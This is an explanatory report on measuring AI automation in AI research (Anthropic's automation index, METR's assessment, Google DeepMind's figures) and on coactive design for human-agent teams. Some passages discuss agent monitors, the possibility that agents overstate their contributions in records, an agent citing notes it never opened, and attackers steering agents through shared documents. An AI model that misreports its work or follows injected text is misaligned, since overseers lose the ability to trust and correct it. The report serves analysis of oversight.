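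Anthropic also advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It would rather they ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has an interest in this advice, because approval prompts slow its product down. The independent studies support the advice against mandatory approval, but they provide little evidence that monitoring catches more problems than approval does. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

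For such changes, the kind of approval required may matter as much as requiring approval at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two kinds of human check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, the agent hands control back, and the user can change the details or add information before the work continues. The second takes longer and is harder to do without thinking, so it would suit a few irreversible actions better than many routine ones.

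## Automation levels for AI research inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to use automation levels to describe their own research. One reason is the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the work of building the next AI and progress may become too fast for people to follow. Rating a single agent reveals little about how close a company is to that point, because research consists of many jobs, and AI may lead some and barely help with others.

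In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI proposed rating these jobs one by one. Forecasters had relied on easier measures, such as computing power or the length of the software tasks that AI can finish. Epoch AI argues that such measures miss much of the work, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear test of success. The proposal is based on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer researchers is too vague to rate, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers operations, which includes monitoring training runs, maintaining hardware and keeping finished models available to users.

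### Six ratings for a task

Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 based on how much they thought current AI automated it. They call the ratings quite subjective. The table paraphrases their definitions and adds the labels AL0 to AL5 from Anthropic's version of the scale.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally helps to look something up, brainstorm or polish a text | The same work as before |
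| AL2, assists | Makes parts of the task meaningfully faster or better | Drives most of the work and reviews all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the results |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

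Like the driving levels, this scale has six steps that run from no automation to full automation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 compares the two in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), but the comparison is misleading at AL4. A person still supervises and corrects the work at that level, much like a driver at Level 2, whereas a Level 4 car needs no supervision.

Unlike a driving level, which describes a system's design, an AL rating describes how people and AI actually divide a task. The rating can therefore rise because a better model came out or because staff started to trust the old one more.

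The levels up to AL2 depend on how much the AI helps, and those from AL3 up depend mostly on who directs the work. If a model takes one minute to find a bug that would have taken an engineer a week, in a project the engineer otherwise runs alone, the task is still only at AL2.

### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026 and called the result its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people can oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the publication appeared days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down together. Anthropic described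 its methods so that other companies could measure the same things.

According to IT之家, the company went through these steps:

1. It sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from the internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI took part.
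4. A separate Claude model, acting as evaluator, assigned the automation levels.

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

These figures overlap, but subtracting them shows roughly how much of the research was at each level. Nothing reached AL5, so the whole 26 percent was at AL4. At least 64 percent was at AL3, and less than 10 percent was lower. So in a typical piece of research at Anthropic, Claude did large chunks of the work and a person made the decisions.

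### Why a share is better than an average

Anthropic could have published an average level instead, but the scale is ordinal, so the average would depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. Suppose two teams each have four equally important tasks. The table shows their scores using the level numbers and using invented figures for the staff time that AI saves at each level: 5 percent at AL1, 40 percent at AL3 and 90 percent at AL4.

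| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four at AL3 | Two at AL1, two at AL4 |
| Average level | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Average staff time saved | 40% | 47.5% |
| Share at AL3 or above | 100% | 50% |
| Share at AL4 or above | 0% | 50% |

Team A is ahead by average level, but Team B is ahead by time saved. Both sets of numbers put the levels in the right order, so the scale gives no reason to prefer either ranking. The shares in the last two rows depend only on that order, so they stay the same whatever numbers people assign to the levels. They also show that neither team is ahead at every level, which an average doesn't show.

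The share of work at one level still doesn't show how much automation has changed overall. If a company moved all its AL1 work to AL3, its share at AL4 would not change. But if a quarter of Anthropic's work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of it to AL4. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is evidence of change, but it does not mean that Claude did 26 times as much. Publishing the share at every level each month would help readers tell a big shift from a small one.

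Extending the trend is also risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that near full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The first prediction extends an existing trend, but the second requires work to reach AL5, which has no trend to extend because the August figure was zero. The last tasks to reach AL4 may also be the hardest.

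### How the choice of tasks moves the figure

Turning hundreds of ratings into one percentage requires deciding how much each category counts. The example below uses an invented laboratory with four kinds of work.

| Work | Level | Tasks recorded | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | AL4 | 600 | 200 |
| Watching training runs | AL3 | 250 | 300 |
| Repairing the computing cluster | AL3 | 100 | 200 |
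| Deciding what to try next | AL2 | 50 | 300 |

AI leads 25 percent of the work if each category counts equally, 60 percent if each task does, and 20 percent if each hour of staff time does. All three weightings are defensible and use the same ratings.

Counting categories equally makes the result depend on how the work is divided into categories. If the laboratory splits its coding into code for training and code for testing, AI leads two categories out of five, and the figure rises from 25 to 40 percent. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it gives extra categories to the areas where the researchers expected automation to be uneven.

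If a laboratory weights tasks by staff hours, coding counts for less as AI takes it over, because engineers spend less time on it. If their coding time falls from 200 hours to 50, the share of work that AI leads drops from 20 percent to 6, even though AI leads the same tasks. The laboratory could instead count the hours each task would have taken without AI, but it would have to guess them.

The result also depends on which work is sampled. Work that leaves written traces is easier to find in records and Slack messages than a research decision two people make over lunch. Agents leave many such traces, so a sample drawn from records probably overweights their work unless the company corrects for it.

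Anyone measuring automation over time also has to decide whether to keep the list of tasks fixed. Statisticians face the same choice with the basket of goods they use to measure inflation. A fixed list makes February and August comparable, but it goes out of date. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) applies to the company the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science, that automation gives people different work, some of it entirely new, rather than simply less work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes staff turning to "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents are doing. A list from before the agents arrived would leave this work out and make the company look more automated than it is. Updating the list every month would include it, but part of any rise or fall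 in measured automation would then come from the change in the list.

Epoch AI notes that some tasks may never need automating, because AI systems could do without them. For example, people write memos to summarise results for colleagues, but AI systems may have other ways to share results. A company could therefore fully automate everything that matters while some tasks on the list remain at AL2.

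### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

A model can rate hundreds of categories every month using the same instructions, a task that would take staff away from their other work. If its ratings are always a little too high, they can still show a trend, because most of the error cancels out when one month is compared with another. But if the company switches to a newer model partway through, some of the apparent change would come from the change of rater.

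The main worry is that the evaluator and the agents it rates come from the same model family. Using a separate evaluator stops an agent from grading itself, but two Claude models may share blind spots. If agents tend to overstate their own contributions in project records, a related model may be too likely to accept those accounts.

AL3 and AL4 are also hard for any rater to tell apart. Suppose Claude writes all the code for an experiment, and the researcher rejects its first two designs. One rater might call this AL4 because the researcher made a high-level request and some corrections, while another might call it AL3 because a person made the decisions. The headline figure depends on where raters draw this line. Cihon and colleagues found that human raters had similar trouble with a simpler three-step scale.

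Surveying employees is not clearly better. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the number of people surveyed and the wording of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic could reasonably check Claude's ratings by having the people who did the work, and some outsiders, rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's, and publishing how often the ratings agree. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures like this one. They would be useful partly because Anthropic has conflicting interests in the result. A high figure advertises Claude and supports Amodei's case for slowing down, but a high figure at AL5 would alarm regulators.

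### How much supervision is left at AL4

The finding that no work was fully autonomous depends on what counts as supervising. Wilmers and colleagues report that in August, agents that staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced, so people who supervise at AL4 must skip much of that output.

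Software does most of the checking. In August, a monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Other monitors review finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to human reviewers. Such monitoring may be a good way to catch dangerous actions, but if an employee approves a result without reading it, the task is nominally at AL4 and in practice close to AL5. An evaluator can't easily tell from the approval record whether the employee read the result.

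### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An automation level does not show how fast research is progressing. From August to October 2026, METR investigated the pace of research at Anthropic. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

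METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

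The result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR said the estimate may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

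METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". This finding comes from outside Anthropic and is consistent with the company's zero at AL5.

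The 26 percent is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If AI led 26 percent of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and finished all of it instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), because the other 74 percent would still take as long as before. If METR's estimate is right, much of the speed-up must come from elsewhere, most likely from the much larger share of the work at AL3, where people still make the decisions but get through far more work.

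Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

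A disagreement over the wording of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what outside access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public wording would be just as accurate if the factor were 1.2. Any statistic that reports only whether a value is above or below a threshold has this weakness, including the share of work at AL4.

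The line mattered because Anthropic ties safety measures to it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind's 88 percent

Figures that Google DeepMind published in October 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company reported no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

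The figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic measure different things, so one cannot subtract 88 from 100 and conclude that AI leads 12 percent of the work at Google DeepMind and 26 percent at Anthropic.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What the company counted | Research and development tasks | Code changes |
| What the figure records | AI led 26% | A human had to steer or contribute to 88% |
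| If a person corrects the AI once and approves the result | Can count as led by AI | Counts as needing a human |

The last row matters most. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug, tells it once to try a different file, and approves the fix, the task counts as AI-led on Epoch AI's scale, because AL4 allows for correction. In Google DeepMind's figures, it falls in the 88 percent because a human steered the agent. Two companies that work in the same way could therefore publish these two different numbers. Writing code is also only part of research, and is probably easier to automate than deciding which experiments to run.

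The share of code that AI writes is even less informative about who is in charge, because a company could reach 100 percent with every change at AL3. Across Google, the share rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent by autumn 2025 and later to 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, and human developers reviewed the code after AI generated it.

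The claims about speed are easier to compare, since both are based on tracking each company's models on a capability index over time. They may reflect a real difference between the companies, but the indexes are different, METR's estimate for Anthropic has a wide range, and Google DeepMind's account is self-reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in November 2026.

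To compare their levels of automation, the two companies would have to rate the same list of tasks, using the same weights and raters. They could start with Epoch AI's list, and sharing it would not require either company to reveal how it trains its models.

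## Coactive design as an alternative to levels

Coactive design is a method that starts from how a person and a machine rely on each other and shapes the automation to support that reliance. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) developed it with Delft University of Technology. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because levels don't account for this mutual reliance. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned the criticism into a procedure for engineers. The method also tries to account for teamwork, which levels leave out, according to one of the seven objections that Bradshaw and others raised in 2013.

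### A solo and a duet

Designers usually decide which jobs go to the machine and then build a screen for the person who supervises it. Johnson and colleagues argue that this misses work that neither side would have if it were alone. They borrow the linguist Herbert Clark's comparison between playing a solo and playing a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both, but in the duet she also has to listen, keep time with her partner and recover when he loses his place, which she can't learn by practising alone.

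Coding agents had a similar problem at the start of 2026. In *CooperBench* (2026), agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The paper suggests that working with people takes the same coordination skills, but the experiment didn't test this because it only compared agents with agents.

In the 2014 paper, Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of relationships that people and machines use to manage what they need from each other in joint work. Some of these needs are hard, meaning that the work cannot go ahead unless they are met, as when a cargo wagon needs an engine to move. Others are soft, meaning that they help but are not required, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. An AI agent has a hard need for a password that only its user knows. It has a soft need if the user knows that a dataset is out of date,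 because the agent could finish without being told but the result would be worse. User roles such as approver mostly cover hard needs. Johnson and colleagues think that soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones, though this is their impression rather than a measurement.

Help can also create new needs. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then has to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a user who agrees to check an agent's references needs a way to find out where each one came from.

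### What each side must see, predict and change

Johnson and colleagues sort these needs into three kinds.

- **Observability** means that each side can see what matters about the other's state, the task and the surroundings. For example, a coding agent lists the tests it skipped as well as those it ran.
- **Predictability** means that each side's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. If an agent always names the files it will change and then changes only those, its user can safely work on the rest.
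- **Directability** means that each side can influence what the other does, through orders, suggestions or warnings. A user might tell a travel agent halfway through a booking to avoid night flights, and it would change the flights but keep the hotel.

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. A detailed log makes an agent observable but doesn't let the user change what it does. An off switch makes the agent directable in a crude way, but the user may not know when to use it.

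All three apply in both directions, so an agent writing a report also needs to notice when its user has edited it. Sheridan and Verplank's original table, which had separate columns for human and computer, recorded some of this exchange, but only for one decision at a time.

The designer aims to provide enough of each but not more, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. For example, users stop reading permission prompts when they see too many.

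### Interdependence analysis, step by step

To find out how much is enough, designers fill in a table.

1. They break the work into parts and list what each part requires, such as sensing something, knowing something, making a decision or taking an action.
2. They list the possible arrangements for each part. Each has one performer, with everyone else as a potential helper. They then swap the roles.
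3. They give every performer and helper a colour.
4. They look for risky combinations and for chances to help.
5. They choose which arrangements to support, and work out what each side must see, predict and be able to change.
6. They build something that meets these needs, then check whether it has upset any other part of the work.

The colours mean different things for performers and helpers.

| Colour | Performer | Helper |
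|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Has to help, because the performer cannot finish alone |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A yellow performer with a red helper is a worrying combination because the performer will sometimes fail and the helper cannot assist. A designer can make the performer more reliable, choose another performer, or give the helper a way to assist.

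Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the fifth step with a robot vehicle from Terrence Fong's 2001 research. The robot could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one, so it was a yellow performer. A person who saw the obstacle could judge better. The person therefore needed a view of it (observability), the robot had to ask before it went on (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). Fong met all three needs with a handheld computer that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

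### Planning a footstep and taking it

The institute used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could help after disasters. The institute's robot, a humanoid called Atlas, had to walk over mud, hills and debris. In the first round, the robot was simulated, and the operator saw its surroundings only through an interface, with a delay of at least half a second.

Walking has two parts with very different tables. One is taking the step, which requires constant balancing. The delay meant an operator could contribute little, so the operator's rating as helper was close to red. The team saw this in the analysis and worked hard to make the walking software reliable.

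The other part is choosing where to place the feet, and an operator can help a great deal with this. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes an interface that drew the planned footsteps on a map made from laser scans and coloured them by how dangerous they seemed. The operator could drag the end of the path to a new place. In later software, the operator could pause the robot, correct a single misplaced footstep, and let the robot continue from where it had stopped.

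A level describes this poorly. The robot's planning is near level 6 on the 1978 scale, because the robot chooses its steps and shows them in time for somebody to object. A robot that showed its steps in the same way but offered only a stop button would also be near level 6, yet one bad footstep would end its walk. The level also leaves out whether the operator can see the rubble well enough to recognise a bad footstep. It would also keep changing, because operators left the robot mostly alone on flat ground and became more involved on difficult ground, without switching modes.

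A fall in the 2015 finals shows that being able to control a robot is of little use to operators who don't know when they need to intervene. Atlas's ankles do not bend far enough for it to step down and forward easily, so the team normally changed the robot's posture first, for instance by making it lean forward. On one step down from a pile of cinder blocks, the team didn't realise this was necessary. The robot's ankle reached its limit, and the robot fell backwards.

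### The report-writing agent

The same analysis works for software. Feng and colleagues illustrated their five user roles with an agent that writes a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The ratings in the table below are invented for illustration and assume that the user is an economist who cannot program.

| Part of the work | Agent performs | User helps | User performs | Agent helps |
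|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which effects to study | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |
| Find and judge sources | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Download data that needs a login | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |
| Write and run the analysis code | Yellow | Red | Red | Does not apply |
| Interpret the results | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

The agent is orange in the first row because it can list possible effects but doesn't know what the user wants the report for. It is orange in the third because it can download a file but has no password. In both cases it needs something from the user, so the designer must give it a way to ask.

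The code is the risky part because the agent sometimes makes mistakes that the economist can't find by reading the program. The agent should therefore first use its code to reproduce a figure she knows well, such as last year's unemployment rate. If the number is wrong, she will notice. This is better than a permission prompt before the code runs, which would add an approval but no safety. The check moves her from red to yellow as a helper without requiring her to learn to program.

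For sources, the user and the agent are both yellow in either role, so it is worth letting each help the other. The user needs to see which sources the agent read, which it skipped, and which passage supports each claim. She also needs to be able to predict what it will do at a paywall and to reject a source without restarting the report.

Two versions of this agent could have the same user role but quite different needs. Suppose both plan the work themselves and stop only for logins and before sending the report to anyone, so the user of either is an approver at Level 4. One searches the web for its material, and the other uses only data files that the user has already checked.

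| | Agent that searches the web | Agent that uses the user's files |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | 4, approver | 4, approver |
| Where it is most likely to go wrong | Choosing and reading sources | Calculating |
| What the user most needs to see | Sources used and skipped, with the passage behind each claim | The assumptions behind each figure, and any data left out |
| What the user most needs to change | The list of sources | An assumption or a definition |

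A developer who knew only that both agents were at Level 4 might give them the same approval screen and the same log. A list of sources would be nearly useless to the second agent's user, who chose them.

A change made partway through a task also affects later steps. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which likewise starts from the dependencies between people and AI, takes three kinds of dependency from Malone and Crowston's coordination theory. One activity may need the output of another, several may share a resource, or two may have to happen at related times. Rejecting a source in the economic report involves the first kind. Every chart that used the source is now wrong, and the agent needs a record of which results came from which source to redo only the affected ones. Without that record, a "remove source" button would delete the reference but leave the numbers unchanged.

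### The record in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The main evidence for coactive design is how well the institute's team did in the contest. In the virtual round of 2013, 26 teams from eight countries operated the same simulated Atlas. The robot had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and open a valve, and drive a car. Each team had five 30-minute attempts at each task.

DARPA limited communication with the robot to encourage autonomous solutions. Johnson and colleagues instead designed for a robot and an operator working together, and accepted the penalty for using more communication. They won with 52 points out of 60, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. They credit their ability to recover when something went wrong. Their robot fell 12 times, as did Worcester's, and they were not the fastest team.

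Their best example is a script for picking up the hose. They first recorded a successful attempt and had the robot play it back. This kept failing, partly because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abandon the script and record a new one. In the third version, the operator could change, repeat or skip an action.

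In the contest, the team ran 50 scripts over the five hose attempts, and half of the scripts needed no intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight by trying again or doing the job another way. The second version had given the operator observability without directability, and the team judged it inadequate.

Rarely used controls mattered too. Operators gave 99 percent of their arm commands by moving an on-screen virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach that position. For the other 1 percent, they controlled individual joints. The team calculated that without joint control it would have failed three of the five attempts. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control would probably have removed it.

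*Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team came first or second in all three rounds, including the later ones with the real robot. Only three of the 23 teams in the 2015 finals completed all eight tasks within the hour, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*. IHMC came second, finishing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

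None of this is a controlled comparison with levels, because nobody built one version of a system from a scale of levels and another from an interdependence table, then gave both to similar operators. The teams also differed in staff, software and, by the finals, robots. IHMC gives other reasons for its success, including software whose parts could fail and restart without bringing down the robot. Its operators practised several times a day in the last weeks before the finals. A co-pilot kept a checklist of earlier mistakes and stepped in when the main operator was about to make one. The team found that this prevented many failures.

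The finals also show that a team could build a similar system without coactive design. The Robot Report describes IHMC's approach as a "sliding scale of autonomy", in which the operator took over when the robot seemed stuck. The leader of Carnegie Mellon's third-placed team said it had used a similar approach. The winner, from the Korean university KAIST, had a different robot and software made for poor communication links. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented their interface without coactive design, and claim only that the method makes such ideas easier to find again and to evaluate.

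The three versions of the script are probably better evidence than the rankings, because the team, the robot and the task stayed the same. But the team published no failure counts for the first two versions and was improving the rest of its software at the same time. The people who judged each version had also invented the method.

### Effort, unexpected tasks and the missing label

Interdependence analysis is a lot of work. If each of $n$ people and machines takes a turn as the performer, with the others as helpers, every part of the job needs $n^2$ ratings. A job with 20 parts needs 80 ratings for one user and one agent, and 500 for one user and four agents. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025), a position paper, recommends coactive design for AI agents but says that putting it into practice "remains a complex challenge".

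The team recovers some of that effort later. The institute's team had nine months to prepare for the virtual round. Its table showed that an operator could easily recognise a hose, so the team spent none of that time on software to recognise hoses. A team aiming for the highest possible level of autonomy would have had to build that software.

A harder problem is that designers need to know the tasks in advance. DARPA kept the details of each attempt secret, but every team knew that one task would involve a hose. The developer of a general assistant doesn't know what its users will ask for. Designers could instead analyse kinds of work that recur, such as reading sources, running code or spending money. They could also have the agent draft a table at the start of each job, but then it would be rating its own reliability, and the agents in *HiL-Bench* often failed to notice that they lacked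 information.

The ratings also depend on who the user is and which model the agent runs on. An economist who could program would not be rated red in the fourth row of the example. A product with a million users would need several tables, and somebody would have to review them whenever the model changed.

The colours show whether a person could help, but not whether the person will be paying attention. An analyst would presumably have rated the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment yellow, yet most of them approved the dangerous command. The operators in the Robotics Challenge were highly trained, worked for an hour or less at a time, and in the finals had a colleague watching for their mistakes. Few people supervise a coding agent under such conditions. An interdependence table for AI agents should probably also rate how likely the helper is to notice a problem, based on tests where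 possible.

*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey of ways for people and AI to work together, criticises coactive design for neglecting robustness and security. This matters more for AI agents than for a robot in a contest, because an attacker may be able to use whatever lets the user redirect the agent. If an agent follows a plan in a shared document, anyone who can edit the document can direct it. The table would need a colour for people who should have no influence on the agent, which coactive design does not provide.

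Finally, the analysis doesn't give buyers and regulators a short label to use. A law can require extra checks for a Level 5 agent, and a contract can forbid one, but neither can easily refer to a table of forty coloured cells. The table could be reduced to a count of the parts where the agent is unreliable and nobody can help, but that count would depend on how finely the analyst had divided the work. This hardly matters to a design team, which uses the table only for its own work.

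### Coactive design for language-model agents

At least one recent agent applies coactive design directly. *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes Alicia, a personal agent that Ouilhet Olmos built and has used since January 2026. Alicia answers questions from an archive of notes, some of which it wrote. Ouilhet Olmos takes directability from coactive design and extends it to memory and training. When a conversation changes what the agent remembers or learns, the user should be able to inspect the change later, dispute it and undo it.

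The main finding concerns observability. Alicia answered a question in Spanish and cited a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. The link worked, but Alicia had not opened the note for that answer. It had repeated an interpretation from one of its own summaries, which credited the note, and had not cited the summary. Nothing in the note supported the claim.

A reviewer then examined 33 of the agent's citations and judged that 20 had reached the answer through an intermediate document that the answer did not cite. Even among 12 citations to notes that the agent had retrieved, the reviewer found no support for five in the excerpts supplied. No user role would reveal this fault. An approver, for example, could check that every link worked and still believe that the sources supported the answer.

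Alicia does not yet meet its own standard. Ouilhet Olmos concludes that the only control clearly available to an ordinary user is confirming an email before the agent sends it. Tracing a claim or correcting a source still requires the builder's access to the files. The same person built the agent, uses it and devised the framework for judging it, and did not compare it with an agent designed differently. The case is decent evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show that coactive design solves it.

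*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) comes closer to a proper test of directability, though not of coactive design as a whole. It compares two prototypes of planning software in which a person and a language model plan together. The baseline offers the usual ways of giving feedback and editing. The other prototype, AMBIPOM, adds feedback aimed at one part of the plan and edits to its overall structure. Every participant used both prototypes, which had similar interfaces, and the researchers compared efficiency, effort and success. A test of coactive design could make a similar comparison at the design stage. Two groups of designers would start with the same agent, one group using a list of user roles and the other an interdependence table, and the same people would then try both groups' designs.
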